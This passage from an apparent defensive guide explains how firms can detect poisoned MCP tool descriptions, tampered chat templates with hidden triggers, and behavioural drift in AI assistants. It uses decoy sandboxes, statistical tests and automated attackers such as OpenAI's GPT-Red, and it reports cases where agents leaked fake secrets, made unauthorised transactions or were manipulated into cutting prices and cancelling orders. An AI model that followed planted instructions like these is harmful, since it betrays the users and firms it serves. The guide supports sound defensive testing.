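A separate monitoring program is more likely to miss changes. The official Python client for the Model Context Protocol caches lists by default and answers repeated requests from that cache until the freshness period ends. A monitor that uses this client could therefore report no change without having contacted the server, so it should bypass the cache.

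Long tool lists arrive in several pages, and each page can have its own freshness period. If the server changes its tools between requests, the combined list may contain duplicates or gaps. An application should fetch all the pages again before it fingerprints the list, or it may raise a false alarm.

The revision also recommends that servers list their tools in the same order each time, according to the Model Context Protocol's summary of changes. This is meant to make stored lists more useful, but it also removes one cause of false mismatches. Servers may not follow the recommendation, so an operator should still sort the tools before computing a fingerprint.

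A server whose tools vary with the user's credentials should mark its list as private, which forbids applications from sharing a stored copy between users with different access rights. The operator then needs a separate set of fingerprints for each level of access.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Pinning misses components that were already harmful when the firm approved them, and these may be common, judging by OX Security's 82% figure.

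A server's code can also change while its descriptions stay the same. The currency converter could start recording every amount that employees enter, and the model would still receive the approved description. A fingerprint of the package would reveal the new code if the connector runs on the firm's own computers, but the firm normally can't see code that runs on the supplier's computers.

To find problems like these, an operator has to compare the text with something other than its own earlier version.

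### The publisher's copy of a chat template

When a volunteer repackages an open-weight model, the developer's chat template can serve as the reference. The tester extracts the template from the downloaded file, gets the original from the developer's official page and compares the two line by line. Line endings and the spacing between commands can differ harmlessly, so the tester can standardise those before comparing the templates, but should not change any text that reaches the model.

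The comparison can expose a planted instruction while it is still dormant, which running both templates on sample conversations may not.

Many differences will be legitimate. People who repackage models sometimes fix a bug in the original template, add support for tools or change the default system prompt. The developer may also have corrected the template since the volunteer copied it, and then even an untampered file will differ from the current original. Comparing the file with the version from the date of the copy avoids this false alarm.

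The reviewer can start with added lines that insert fixed sentences or make the result depend on words in a message, since a poisoned template needs both. Neither proves an attack, because a default system prompt is also a fixed sentence, and some genuine templates search earlier replies for the markers around a model's reasoning to remove that reasoning. Someone therefore has to work out what each added condition does. Once the reviewer approves a customised template, the firm can pin that version and avoid investigating the same differences again.

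### Comparing a description with the tool's code

If a connector's source code is available, a tester can check whether the code does what the text claims. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for 10,240 MCP servers in *Don't believe everything you read*. Their program traced which functions in the code call one another, and a language model summarised what each chain of functions did. The program then measured how much of this behaviour the server's documentation described.

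| Match between documentation and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The researchers describe the last two groups, roughly 13% of servers, as having substantial mismatches. One of these servers, a connector to a brokerage service, could place and cancel orders, but its documentation did not mention this. An agent with access to it could trade with real money without the user expecting it.

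A developer may have forgotten to document a function, so the 13% does not measure poisoning. The program also read general documentation, such as the code's introductory file, rather than the individual tool descriptions that a model receives. Li and colleagues report no check of how often the program was right.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tool descriptions with the tools' code. The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 17,030 of these had both a description and code that they could compare. A language model found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it compared, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

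The largest group, 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, claimed to do things their code could not do. Li and colleagues had deliberately ignored such claims, which probably helps explain why Shi and colleagues' reconstruction of the earlier method found only 90 of 197 confirmed inconsistencies.

The wording of the question strongly affected the model's verdict. When Shi and colleagues asked whether a description was consistent with the code, the model found 47% of the inconsistencies in a hand-checked sample. It found all of them when asked whether the description was inconsistent, but 21% of its alarms were false. Their method, DCIChecker, uses both questions and a third prompt to settle disagreements. It found 192 of the 197 inconsistencies, with 8 false alarms.

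The 97% figure probably overstates DCIChecker's recall in ordinary use. The sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent, but in the full collection it called about eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent. It missed 5 inconsistencies among the 200 tools it had called consistent, or 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed about 378 among all 15,123 tools it called consistent, and its recall would be about 83%. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, but an operator should expect DCIChecker to miss more than 3% of inconsistencies.

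### Writing a new description from the code

An operator can also discard the supplier's description and generate another. TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built, does this in three stages:

1. It finds the code that a particular tool uses and removes parts that the tool can never reach.
2. A language model writes a description from the remaining code. The system first deletes the programmer's comments and shortens long names, since an attacker could use either to influence the model.
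3. An agent tests the claims in the description by running the tool. The system then removes or corrects any claim that proves false.

The third stage caught a mistake in the description of a spreadsheet tool. According to the first draft, the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, so TRUSTDESC changed the description to require the sign.

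Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with generated ones, averaged across the four models that wrote them. The paper reports this difference of 3.6 percentage points as a 4.3% improvement, which is the relative gain. The researchers derived half of the tasks from the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favoured those descriptions. Replacing the supplier's text at least did not make the tools harder to use. Gemini 3 Flash took 26 seconds to write a new description, at a cost of about 1.3 cents.

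The evidence on security is thinner. The researchers collected seven poisoned descriptions that others had published, and none of the harmful instructions or misleading claims appeared in the new versions. They checked this by reading the text and did not run the attacks.

They also had a model try to promote a tool by putting flattering words into the names in its code. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered tool 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean the names had no effect. The rate did not trend upward, which the researchers take as a sign of resilience. But an attacker would publish the most successful version, so the best round matters more than the trend. With only 12 tools in the test, the best round's result may have been luck.

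TRUSTDESC requires the source code and assumes that the code is not malicious. If a converter's code secretly copied financial data, an accurate description might mention the copying, but TRUSTDESC would not stop it. The operator also has to generate a new description whenever the code changes, and can pin it together with the version of the code it was generated from.

### When the text stays the same and the behaviour changes

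Behavioural drift is a change in what a system does while its instruction text stays the same, often because the provider has replaced the model. Comparing fingerprints of the instruction layer does not detect this drift, because every fingerprint still matches.

An operator can look for behavioural drift by giving the old and new systems the same requests and comparing the results. Suppose the office assistant has a rule to ask for confirmation before it sends email outside the firm. Testers save 200 varied requests that should trigger this rule and run each one on both systems, with test mailboxes and the same settings and documents. They might get these results:

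| | New system asks | New system does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Old system asks | 174 | 16 |
| Old system does not ask | 4 | 6 |

The old system followed the rule 190 times and the new one 178 times. Part of this difference could be chance, and McNemar's test, a standard statistical method for paired results, estimates how likely that is. It uses only the 20 requests on which the systems differed, not the 180 on which they did the same thing. If both systems were equally reliable, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favour either system.

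Let n be the number of requests with different results and b the larger of the two counts, here 20 and 16. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. In this example, p is 2 × 6,196 / 1,048,576, or about 1.2%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result, so the testers have good reason to think that the assistant now follows the rule less often.

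The test does not identify the cause. If the old model is still available, the testers can repeat the test on it with everything else unchanged. If the old results return, the new model is the likely explanation. If they don't, something else has changed, perhaps a setting or a connector's code.

A small set of requests can miss real drift. If the systems differ on only five requests, p is at least 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold, even when all five favour the old system. Running the same request many times does not solve this, because the test assumes independent results and repeated runs of one request are not independent. Testers who repeat requests should first combine the runs into one result per request, for example by taking the majority.

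Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that ran the test every day with a 5% threshold could get up to 18 a year without any drift. A 1% threshold would reduce that to at most about four, but the team would need more requests to detect the same change.

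## Tests of behaviour: planted decoys, repeated trials and automated attackers

Comparing an old assistant with a new one can reveal drift, and the same method can expose a poisoned component. Testers run identical requests with the suspect component and with a clean substitute in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that cannot reach real people or data. If the assistant opens a password file only when the suspect component is present, that component is the likely cause, even if nobody has found an instruction to do so in its text.

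### A paired test of one component

Suppose the firm from the first section has doubts about its currency converter. Its testers could proceed as follows:

1. Build a sandbox with the model, settings and connectors that employees use. Send all outgoing mail and web traffic to a test server that records everything and delivers nothing.
2. Plant decoys, such as a file containing a fake password and a contract with invented terms. Give each a unique code that software can find in the logs, and put it where no test task has a reason to look.
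3. Prepare two versions of the assistant. One has the suspect converter, and the other has the same tool with a plain description that the testers wrote themselves.
4. Give both versions the same requests, starting each run with a fresh session and identical memory. Include requests that have nothing to do with currencies, since a description can affect other tools.
5. Record every tool call with all its parameters, every file the assistant opens and everything it sends.
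6. Compare the two records, request by request.

Removing the converter would make a poorer comparison, because the model might act differently just from having one tool fewer. The clean substitute for a chat template is the publisher's copy, and for a system prompt it is the last approved version. If the converter's code is also suspect, the testers need a substitute for that too.

The assistant's final reply is weak evidence of whether an attack succeeded. Users tend to see only this reply, so an attack can succeed without their noticing (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026). The tool calls are better evidence, as long as the record includes their parameters.

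An opened decoy needs little statistical analysis because no test task requires opening it. If the clean version opens it too, either the testers placed it badly or something else in the system is poisoned. The paired test from the previous section can help determine whether subtler differences, such as one version choosing a certain supplier more often, are due to chance.

Reading a fake password is also less serious than sending it out, so testers should record the two separately. In their trial of agent frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli recorded 255 attacks that delivered the fake secret to the decoy server, 487 that contacted the server without sending it, and 290 that only read the decoy file.

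Their trial also shows why one log is not enough. Several frameworks obscured tool names in their transcripts, so the researchers had to add the malicious server's own log to avoid undercounting. They checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and searched the runs they had scored as safe to see whether the fake secret had been sent anywhere else.

### Is the component poisoned, or would the system obey?

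A test of a suspect component and a test of the system's resistance can use the same sandbox, but they answer different questions:

| | Is this component poisoned? | Would the system obey if it were? |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers compare | The suspect component and a clean substitute | A clean component and a copy with a harmless planted instruction |
| What they plant | Decoy data only | Decoy data and an instruction that names a decoy recipient |
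| What a positive result means | The component probably contains a harmful instruction | The system can follow that kind of instruction |
| What a negative result leaves open | The model may have ignored the instruction, or no request met its trigger | A different wording or position might work |

A decoy recipient is mainly useful for the second question. A real attacker's instruction would name the attacker's address, which the testers don't know in advance. To find out whether a component is poisoned, they have to capture all outgoing mail and look for recipients the task did not require.

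A model that resists planted instructions protects its users, but it also makes poisoned components harder to detect. In Shaikh and Montaruli's trial, Claude Fable 5 almost never obeyed, so a poisoned converter would usually look clean in a test with that model. Amazon Nova Pro obeyed about half the time. Testers should therefore run a component with an easily fooled model as well as their own. Even if their own model resists, the firm may later switch models or share the component with another team.

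Testers need several kinds of planted instruction to learn whether the system would obey. Attacks that tampered with how a tool's parameters are filled in succeeded 51.9% of the time across all the models in the same trial, while attacks that relied on hidden characters never succeeded.

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the chance that the system fails in one run, and n the number of independent runs. The chance that every run passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

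1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the testers need (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

With a failure rate of 3.77%, which OpenAI measured for one of its models, the answer is 78 runs. The number grows quickly as the system improves:

| Failure rate per run | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 3.77% | 78 |
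| 1% | 299 |
| 0.21% | 1,426 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n runs produce no failures. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be about 0.3%.

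Both results depend on independent runs, and repeating one attack is a poor substitute. Suppose a 3.77% average success rate came from some attacks that always worked and others that never did. A tester who picked one attack at random and repeated it 78 times would have only a 3.77% chance of seeing it succeed. To have a 95% chance of seeing a success, the tester would need 78 different attacks. Repeating an attack is still useful because some attacks work only some of the time. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their tests, about one verdict in fifteen changed.

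OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable released model, shows how much it matters whether attempts are independent. OpenAI tested "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work continuously for a user, by having an automated attacker write malicious emails. The attacker made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 series, and none succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/2,638, or about 0.11%. But the attacker kept refining one email within each series, so the attempts were related. Counting each series as one observation gives an upper bound of about 3%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, so the number of attempts alone makes the result look more precise than it is.

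In a second test of 100 runs, OpenAI gave the agents 500 emails per run, including 166 malicious ones, and again recorded no successful attacks. The test included 16,600 malicious emails in total, but still only 100 runs.

### When no request meets the trigger

These calculations assume that every run has some chance of failing. A dormant template gives the model clean input until its trigger appears, so p is zero for every request without the trigger, and no number of such requests will reveal a failure. The 3/n bound remains correct for requests like those in the test, but it does not apply to requests with the trigger.

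The failure rate per run is the share of test requests that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance that the model obeys when the trigger is present. If one request in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model then obeys 90% of the time, testers need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they know the trigger and put it in every request, two runs give them a 99% chance.

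They may be able to find the trigger by reading the template. To react to a phrase, a chat template has to contain a condition that checks for it. The tester can:

1. List every condition in the template, including those that depend on the date, the number of messages or whether tools are available.
2. Write one conversation that meets each condition and another that doesn't.
3. Run the template alone on both, without the model, and compare the outputs.
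4. Investigate any sentence that appears in only one output and that the publisher's documentation doesn't explain.
5. Put the remaining candidate triggers into requests and run the full system.

The third step takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so testers don't need to repeat it. They should also check that every line of the template has run at least once, which standard software tools can do. Some conditions act only in combination, and ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Testing them all is manageable for the template alone but takes a lot of compute with a model and a sandbox.

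Skills and tool descriptions contain conditions written in ordinary language, which testers can turn into test requests. If a skill applies "when the user asks about invoices", the tester has reason to ask about invoices, even if nothing else in the skill looks suspicious. Testers can use the implicit triggers in MCPTox, such as a rule about all file operations, in the same way.

Here too, reading doesn't always reveal the condition. It may be on a linked page that the owner can change, or depend on a value in another file, as in the split attack that Arif and colleagues studied. A model with poisoned parameters contains no readable condition.

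### How OpenAI trained an automated attacker

A fixed set of planted instructions soon becomes out of date, and people are slow to write new ones, so researchers have tried to train models to write them. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why this was difficult for indirect prompt injection. Training needs a grader that can recognise a successful attack, but an indirect injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even an answer in the wrong language, so no single grader covers every goal.

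*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI had built by December 2025 to target the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a much larger OpenAI effort with the same aim.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and a group of defending models learned at the same time:

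1. Each training scenario states which text GPT-Red can control and what counts as a successful attack. It might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how the defender responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender fails in the way the scenario specifies.
4. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
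5. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

The first step avoids the grading problem because each scenario has its own definition of success. The fourth step discourages defenders from refusing everything, which would make them safe but useless.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other companies cannot run it against their own assistants.

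OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on GPT-5.1, an older model, using scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Making more attempts gives a side an advantage, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts for either. The result is still strong evidence that GPT-Red can find attacks outside its training scenarios.

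A trial on a vending machine managed by an AI agent in an OpenAI office is closer to what an operator would face. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An operator should stop at the simulation unless everyone affected has agreed to the live test.

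### The August 2026 results and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI added results from GPT-Red to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Of the two smaller models, Terra failed on 3.32% of indirect attacks and Luna on 2.94%. These rates are the share of attempted attacks that succeeded, so they do not estimate how often real products are breached.

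An older test in the same system card uses known attacks against connectors. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for resisting them was perfect to the three decimal places that OpenAI reports, but an attacker that adapts to the model found failures that this fixed set had missed. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models score too well for it to be useful.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did better than Sol on every comparable test:

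| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red, failures per attempt | About 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, failures per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect attacks collected by Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Gray Swan, which sells security tests for AI systems, took its 1,810 attacks from public contests earlier in 2026. They covered coding, computer use and tool use. If Astra's attempts were independent and each had a 0.21% failure rate, about 3.1% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's estimate is 8.5%, more than twice that. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain the gap, but attacks that differ in strength would have a similar effect. Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant to an operator worried about a persistent attacker.

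The results for dots differ in the other direction. At 0.21% per attempt, 16,600 malicious emails would produce about 35 successful attacks, but OpenAI saw none. These agents had extra rules about when to ask the user for permission, and the test used only emails. So even for a single model, the failure rate depends heavily on the product around it.

Another weakness of GPT-Red's rates is that OpenAI trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested them with the same approach. The scenarios were new, but an attacker with a different style might do better. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports less training so far on images and other non-text material, on attacks that take several turns, and on attempts to get around content rules. The attacker in the August tests also controlled only one message, so those tests do not cover an instruction split between a tool description and a memory.

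### Whether the tests cover tool descriptions

OpenAI's examples of text that GPT-Red can control include files, web banners, emails and tool outputs, but not tool descriptions. Despite its name, the older "Connectors" test also used instructions planted in tool output. In the email tests, the attacker received the definitions of the agent's tools to help it plan, but could not change them.

Results for GPT-5.5 suggest that this omission matters. The model resisted every attack in OpenAI's connector test, again to three decimal places. In Shaikh and Montaruli's trial, where most attacks were in tool descriptions, 12.4% of attacks on it succeeded. The two tests also used different attacks and definitions of success, so the difference in channel may not explain the whole gap. But the connector score would have misled a firm checking whether GPT-5.5 was safe to use with an unfamiliar connector.

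Shaikh and Montaruli's trial also provides evidence on Claude from outside its developer. The 0.4% attack success rate against Claude Fable 5 excludes tests in which the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced any output. Counting those refusals as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but that would be an unfair measure of security because nothing leaked. Still, an employee whose request was refused would have got no work done, so an operator should report these runs separately.

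### Automated red-teaming of MCP agents

Testers outside OpenAI can use mcpvenom, the open-source software used in Shaikh and Montaruli's trial. It includes the attack scenarios, the decoy server and the rules for scoring each run. The scenarios are fixed, and every conversation in the trial had a single turn, so mcpvenom is better suited to repeating a known test after each update than to finding new attacks. Testers also need to add their own runs with clean descriptions.

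*When the Manual Lies* (2026) uses a smaller, fixed set of 32 cases in which an attacker publishes a tool or tampers with an existing project, changing only the tool's description. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time on GPT-4o, one of the eight models tested. GPT-4o is too old for that figure to show how vulnerable current assistants are.

Other researchers have automated the search. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes a program that uses feedback from other models to repeatedly rewrite a tool's description so that an agent misuses a different tool. It substantially outperformed hand-written attacks on the cases from MCPTox, and Shaikh and Montaruli report a success rate of 84.2%. Rashidi mentions another automated system, by He and colleagues, that attacks agents connected to real MCP software.

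These projects cover the channel that OpenAI's published examples leave out. Even if an operator finds no failures with a fixed set of poisoned descriptions, a search aimed at its own assistant could still find one.

### Testing the system or restricting its permissions

Some security specialists think this effort is misdirected. No number of clean runs can prove that a system is safe, since an attacker will look for wording the testers didn't try. They therefore advise limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds, as does David C. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a theoretical paper that claims agents cannot be made fully immune to indirect prompt injection. If that is right, some attack will always work, though it may be hard to find.

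Restrictions work because ordinary software can enforce them. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's own permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and deletions. Suppose the office assistant's mail tool accepts only recipients on an approved list. An email to an attacker's address then fails, whatever the model read. Testers can check this rule with a few ordinary software tests instead of thousands of runs, because it doesn't depend on how a model responds.

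AG2, the framework that rarely completed outgoing calls, offers some accidental evidence for this. The decoy server received nothing from AG2 with any of the 18 models. The agent still read the decoy file in 24 of AG2's 37 vulnerable tests, so the limit stopped the data from leaving but did not make the model harder to fool. AG2 may also have blocked legitimate calls, which is the usual objection to restrictions, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not test this.

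OpenAI tested models on workplace tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was already low and fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%. However, the tasks contained ambiguous instructions rather than planted attacks, and the model could have ignored the policy, whereas a rule in the software would be harder to get around.

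Testers reply that testing also helps developers fix weaknesses. OpenAI says its automated attacker for Atlas finds weaknesses that the company can fix before criminals use them. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that the rate is below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, which is further evidence that training against an automated attacker works. Almost all of these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own products, although the Gray Swan results are consistent with them.

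Restrictions also need testing. In the tests of dots, people posing as colleagues and outside services found weaknesses in the rules about sensitive information and user approval. OpenAI changed the rules and retested some of the scenarios. The vending machine's minimum price of $0.50 gave the owner little protection. Access control did not stop the leaks from Naik and colleagues' personnel assistant.

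The case for restrictions is stronger when the harm requires an action that software can block, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a stranger. A model that fails once in 500 attempts is still a risk if a single failure can empty an account. A spending limit immediately reduces that risk. But a poisoned prompt can also make an assistant recommend the wrong supplier or give false advice. It needs no special permission to do either, so an operator has to rely on checks of the text and tests of behaviour.

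## When to run which test

An application can compare fingerprints every time it loads a tool, using almost no compute, but a behavioural test of a single connector can take more than a thousand runs. An operator therefore needs to match each test to the changes it can detect, and needs a list of what there is to test.

### An inventory of the instruction layer

The inventory should list every prompt, template, connector, skill and memory store. Part of the list for the office assistant from the first section might look like this:

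| Component | Owner | Source | Approved version | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Head of IT | Written in-house | Fingerprint of the full text | None of its own, but it sets rules for every tool |
| Contract-summary template | Legal team | Copied from a public prompt library | Fingerprint, with automatic updates turned off | None |
| Currency converter | Finance team | Supplier's server, version 2.3 | Fingerprints of each tool and of the whole list | Fetch exchange rates |
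| Mail connector | Head of IT | Supplier's server | Fingerprints of each tool and of the whole list | Send email |
| Contract-reading skill | Legal team | Public marketplace | Fingerprints of every file and every linked page | Read the contracts folder |
| Memory store | Head of IT | Conversations and documents | None; the firm keeps dated copies | Both agents can read and write |

The owner should be a named person who can tell a tester whether the firm expected a change. The permissions column helps rank the risks, but one connector's description can affect other tools, so the firm should rank each connector by everything the assistant can do.

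The NSA's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises firms to record the version, patch history and known security concerns of every MCP agent and tool. When someone discloses a flaw, the firm can quickly check whether it uses the affected version. The guidance also warns that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, so each server's maintenance status is worth recording too. DZone's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a webinar for developers, adds each server's credentials and data flows to the list.

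Asking staff what they use will miss some components. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the firm's network for unapproved MCP servers and comparing each scan with the last. A network scan would not find instruction files in a Downloads folder, so the firm also has to search its computers.

### Changes that should trigger a test

| Event | Tests | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a system prompt or template | Review the difference, scan the new text and repeat the saved tests for that feature | Before release |
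| A tool description no longer matches its fingerprint | Review the difference, then run a behavioural test of that connector | Before the model receives the new text |
| Someone requests a new connector or skill | Scan it, compare its description with its code, and run a behavioural test alongside the components its users already have | Before approval |
| A component gains a permission | Check the new limits with ordinary software tests, then repeat the behavioural test | Before the permission takes effect |
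| The firm changes the model or its memory software | Compare the old and new systems on the same requests, and plant harmless instructions to see whether the new one obeys | Before the switch |
| Someone reports an attack elsewhere | Search the inventory for the affected component and turn the attack into a harmless test | The same day, if the firm uses the component |

Software can start most of these tests automatically. For example, a firm's build system can run a set of PyRIT tests when someone edits a prompt. Connector changes are harder to catch because, according to the NSA, a server that a firm already trusts can often change its capabilities or its access to data without anyone's approval. The firm then has to rely on the fingerprint check to detect the change.

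A single check at installation is not enough. The agency describes a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a malicious MCP server displayed a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The harmful version got the user's WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted connector. A nightly monitor with its own connection might also have missed the switch if the server counted each client's uses separately. A check inside the application would have compared the text the model was about to read with the earlier version.

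### Tests that run by the clock

Tests are needed at fixed times because some changes, such as new code on a supplier's server or a new model behind an unchanged name, leave every fingerprint intact. New attack methods can also make an old pass out of date even if the system has not changed.

A firm with 50 connectors might add this timetable to its event-triggered tests:

| Interval | Test |
|---|---|
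| Every night | Compare linked pages with their saved copies, and search for new instruction files |
| Every week | Run full behavioural tests on two of the 50 connectors, and scan the network for unlisted servers |
| Every month | Repeat a fixed set of requests to look for behavioural drift, and trace harmless markers through memory |
| Every three months | Add new attacks to the test set, have people attack the assistant by hand, and practise restoring an earlier version |

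These intervals are examples, and a firm whose assistant can make payments would have reason to test more often. Testing two connectors a week covers all 50 in 25 weeks. The firm could test them in random order, but should record which ones it has tested so that none is left out indefinitely.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose that a firm checks a component every T hours, that the check always detects a change, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The delay before the next check is then anywhere from zero to T hours, and T/2 on average:

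| Check | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 84 hours | 168 hours |
| Nightly | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Before every use | None | None |

A check before use prevents exposure only if the application holds back the new text until someone reviews it. If the application just sends an alert, the reviewer's response time adds to the exposure time.

Behavioural tests do not always detect a problem. If each test has an independent chance d of detecting it, the average delay is

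T × (1/d − 1/2).

If tests run every T hours, the first comes after T/2 hours on average, and each missed detection adds another T. A weekly test that detects a poisoned component half the time would therefore take an average of 252 hours, or ten and a half days, to find it. If no test request ever activates the component's trigger, the detection probability d is zero and more frequent testing will not help.

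A harmful change can also disappear before the next check. If the change lasts w hours and checks run every T hours, the chance that a check falls within that time is w/T, or 100% if w is at least T. The poisoned Amazon Q extension was the newest version for about 31 hours, so a weekly check of the newest release would have had about an 18% chance of examining it, and a daily check would have been certain to. Checking the copies installed on employees' computers would have given the firm more time, because the code stayed there until users updated.

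### What 50 connectors cost to test

Testing all 50 connectors with 20 tasks each, at 78 runs per task, takes 78,000 runs. With 78 runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate is 3.77%. If only three connectors have changed, testing those takes 4,680 runs. Three changes a month is plausible, since the rates Bharti measured for registry entries would mean about two to six among 50 connectors.

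If each run takes two minutes and the firm can do 20 at once, the full set takes 130 hours and the three changed connectors take less than eight. The firm could not finish the full set overnight, whatever its budget. A paired test also runs the same requests with clean substitutes, which doubles both times.

Adding the weekly tests of two connectors brings the total to about 18,200 runs a month, compared with 2.3 million for testing everything every night. In return, the firm accepts that a connector problem that arises without a visible change could remain for up to 25 weeks, until that connector's next full test.

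Testing only the changed connectors also requires loading the others. Fifty connectors form 1,225 pairs, and testing each pair separately would take about 1.9 million runs. Loading all fifty together is more practical, as long as some tasks use the unchanged connectors' tools.

A new model affects all 50 connectors, but the firm does not have to begin with 78,000 runs. It can load all the connectors together and run each of the 20 tasks 78 times, for 1,560 runs. If the assistant opens a decoy file, the testers can remove half the connectors and repeat the test, halving the number of possible sources each time. Six rounds are enough to find a single poisoned connector among 50, provided each round's result is correct. This test is coarse, because 20 tasks won't use every tool and a model may behave differently with so many descriptions in its input. It is a reasonable first pass before the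 firm switches models, with the separate tests to follow.

### False alarms

If the firm ran a statistical test on each of its 50 connectors every day, and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would average one false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. Investigating them at half an hour each would take about 90 hours. A bigger problem may be that reviewers get used to dismissing alarms.

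Testing only changed connectors also reduces false alarms. Three tests a month at the same 1% rate would produce about one every three years.

The firm could also repeat a failed test with new requests before alerting anyone. If the repeat also had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the daily tests would produce a false alarm about once every 200 days. But the repeat could miss a real problem that the first test had detected.

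Repeating a test is suitable for checking small statistical differences, such as an assistant asking for confirmation slightly less often. It is the wrong response when a fake password has reached the test server. If the leak happens in 3.77% of runs, a single repeat will miss it about 96% of the time. OWASP warns testers not to dismiss a serious outcome just because it is rare. A single logged leak should count as a failure unless the testers can trace it to a mistake in the test.

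### Who decides, and what to block

The firm should decide who can block a change before the first test failure. The component's owner can explain the change, but it is better to leave the decision to a security reviewer who is not responsible for meeting the release date. If a senior manager overrules the reviewer, the firm should record the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in four other countries advise that the assistant should have no part in deciding whether a person must approve an action.

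OWASP considers a test failed if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack. An alert can make the risk acceptable if someone would respond fast enough to limit the harm.

A firm could turn that into rules like these:

| Result | Immediate action | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint does not match | Keep the approved text or block the tool | The changed component waits; other work continues |
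| A scanner flags a new skill | Have a person read it | The skill waits |
| A component causes a decoy to leave the sandbox | Disable the component everywhere | Blocked |
| A new model follows a safety rule less often | Repeat with new requests | Blocked if the second test agrees, or at once if the rule protects money or private data |
| A test crashes or its log is incomplete | Repair the test and run it again | Blocked until there is a valid result |

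The last row matters because an automated system may otherwise treat the absence of a recorded failure as a pass.

### Restoring the last approved version

1. Disable the component or reduce the assistant's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that do this automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, so nobody has to be at a desk when it happens.
2. Save the suspect text, the logs and a copy of the memory store for investigation.
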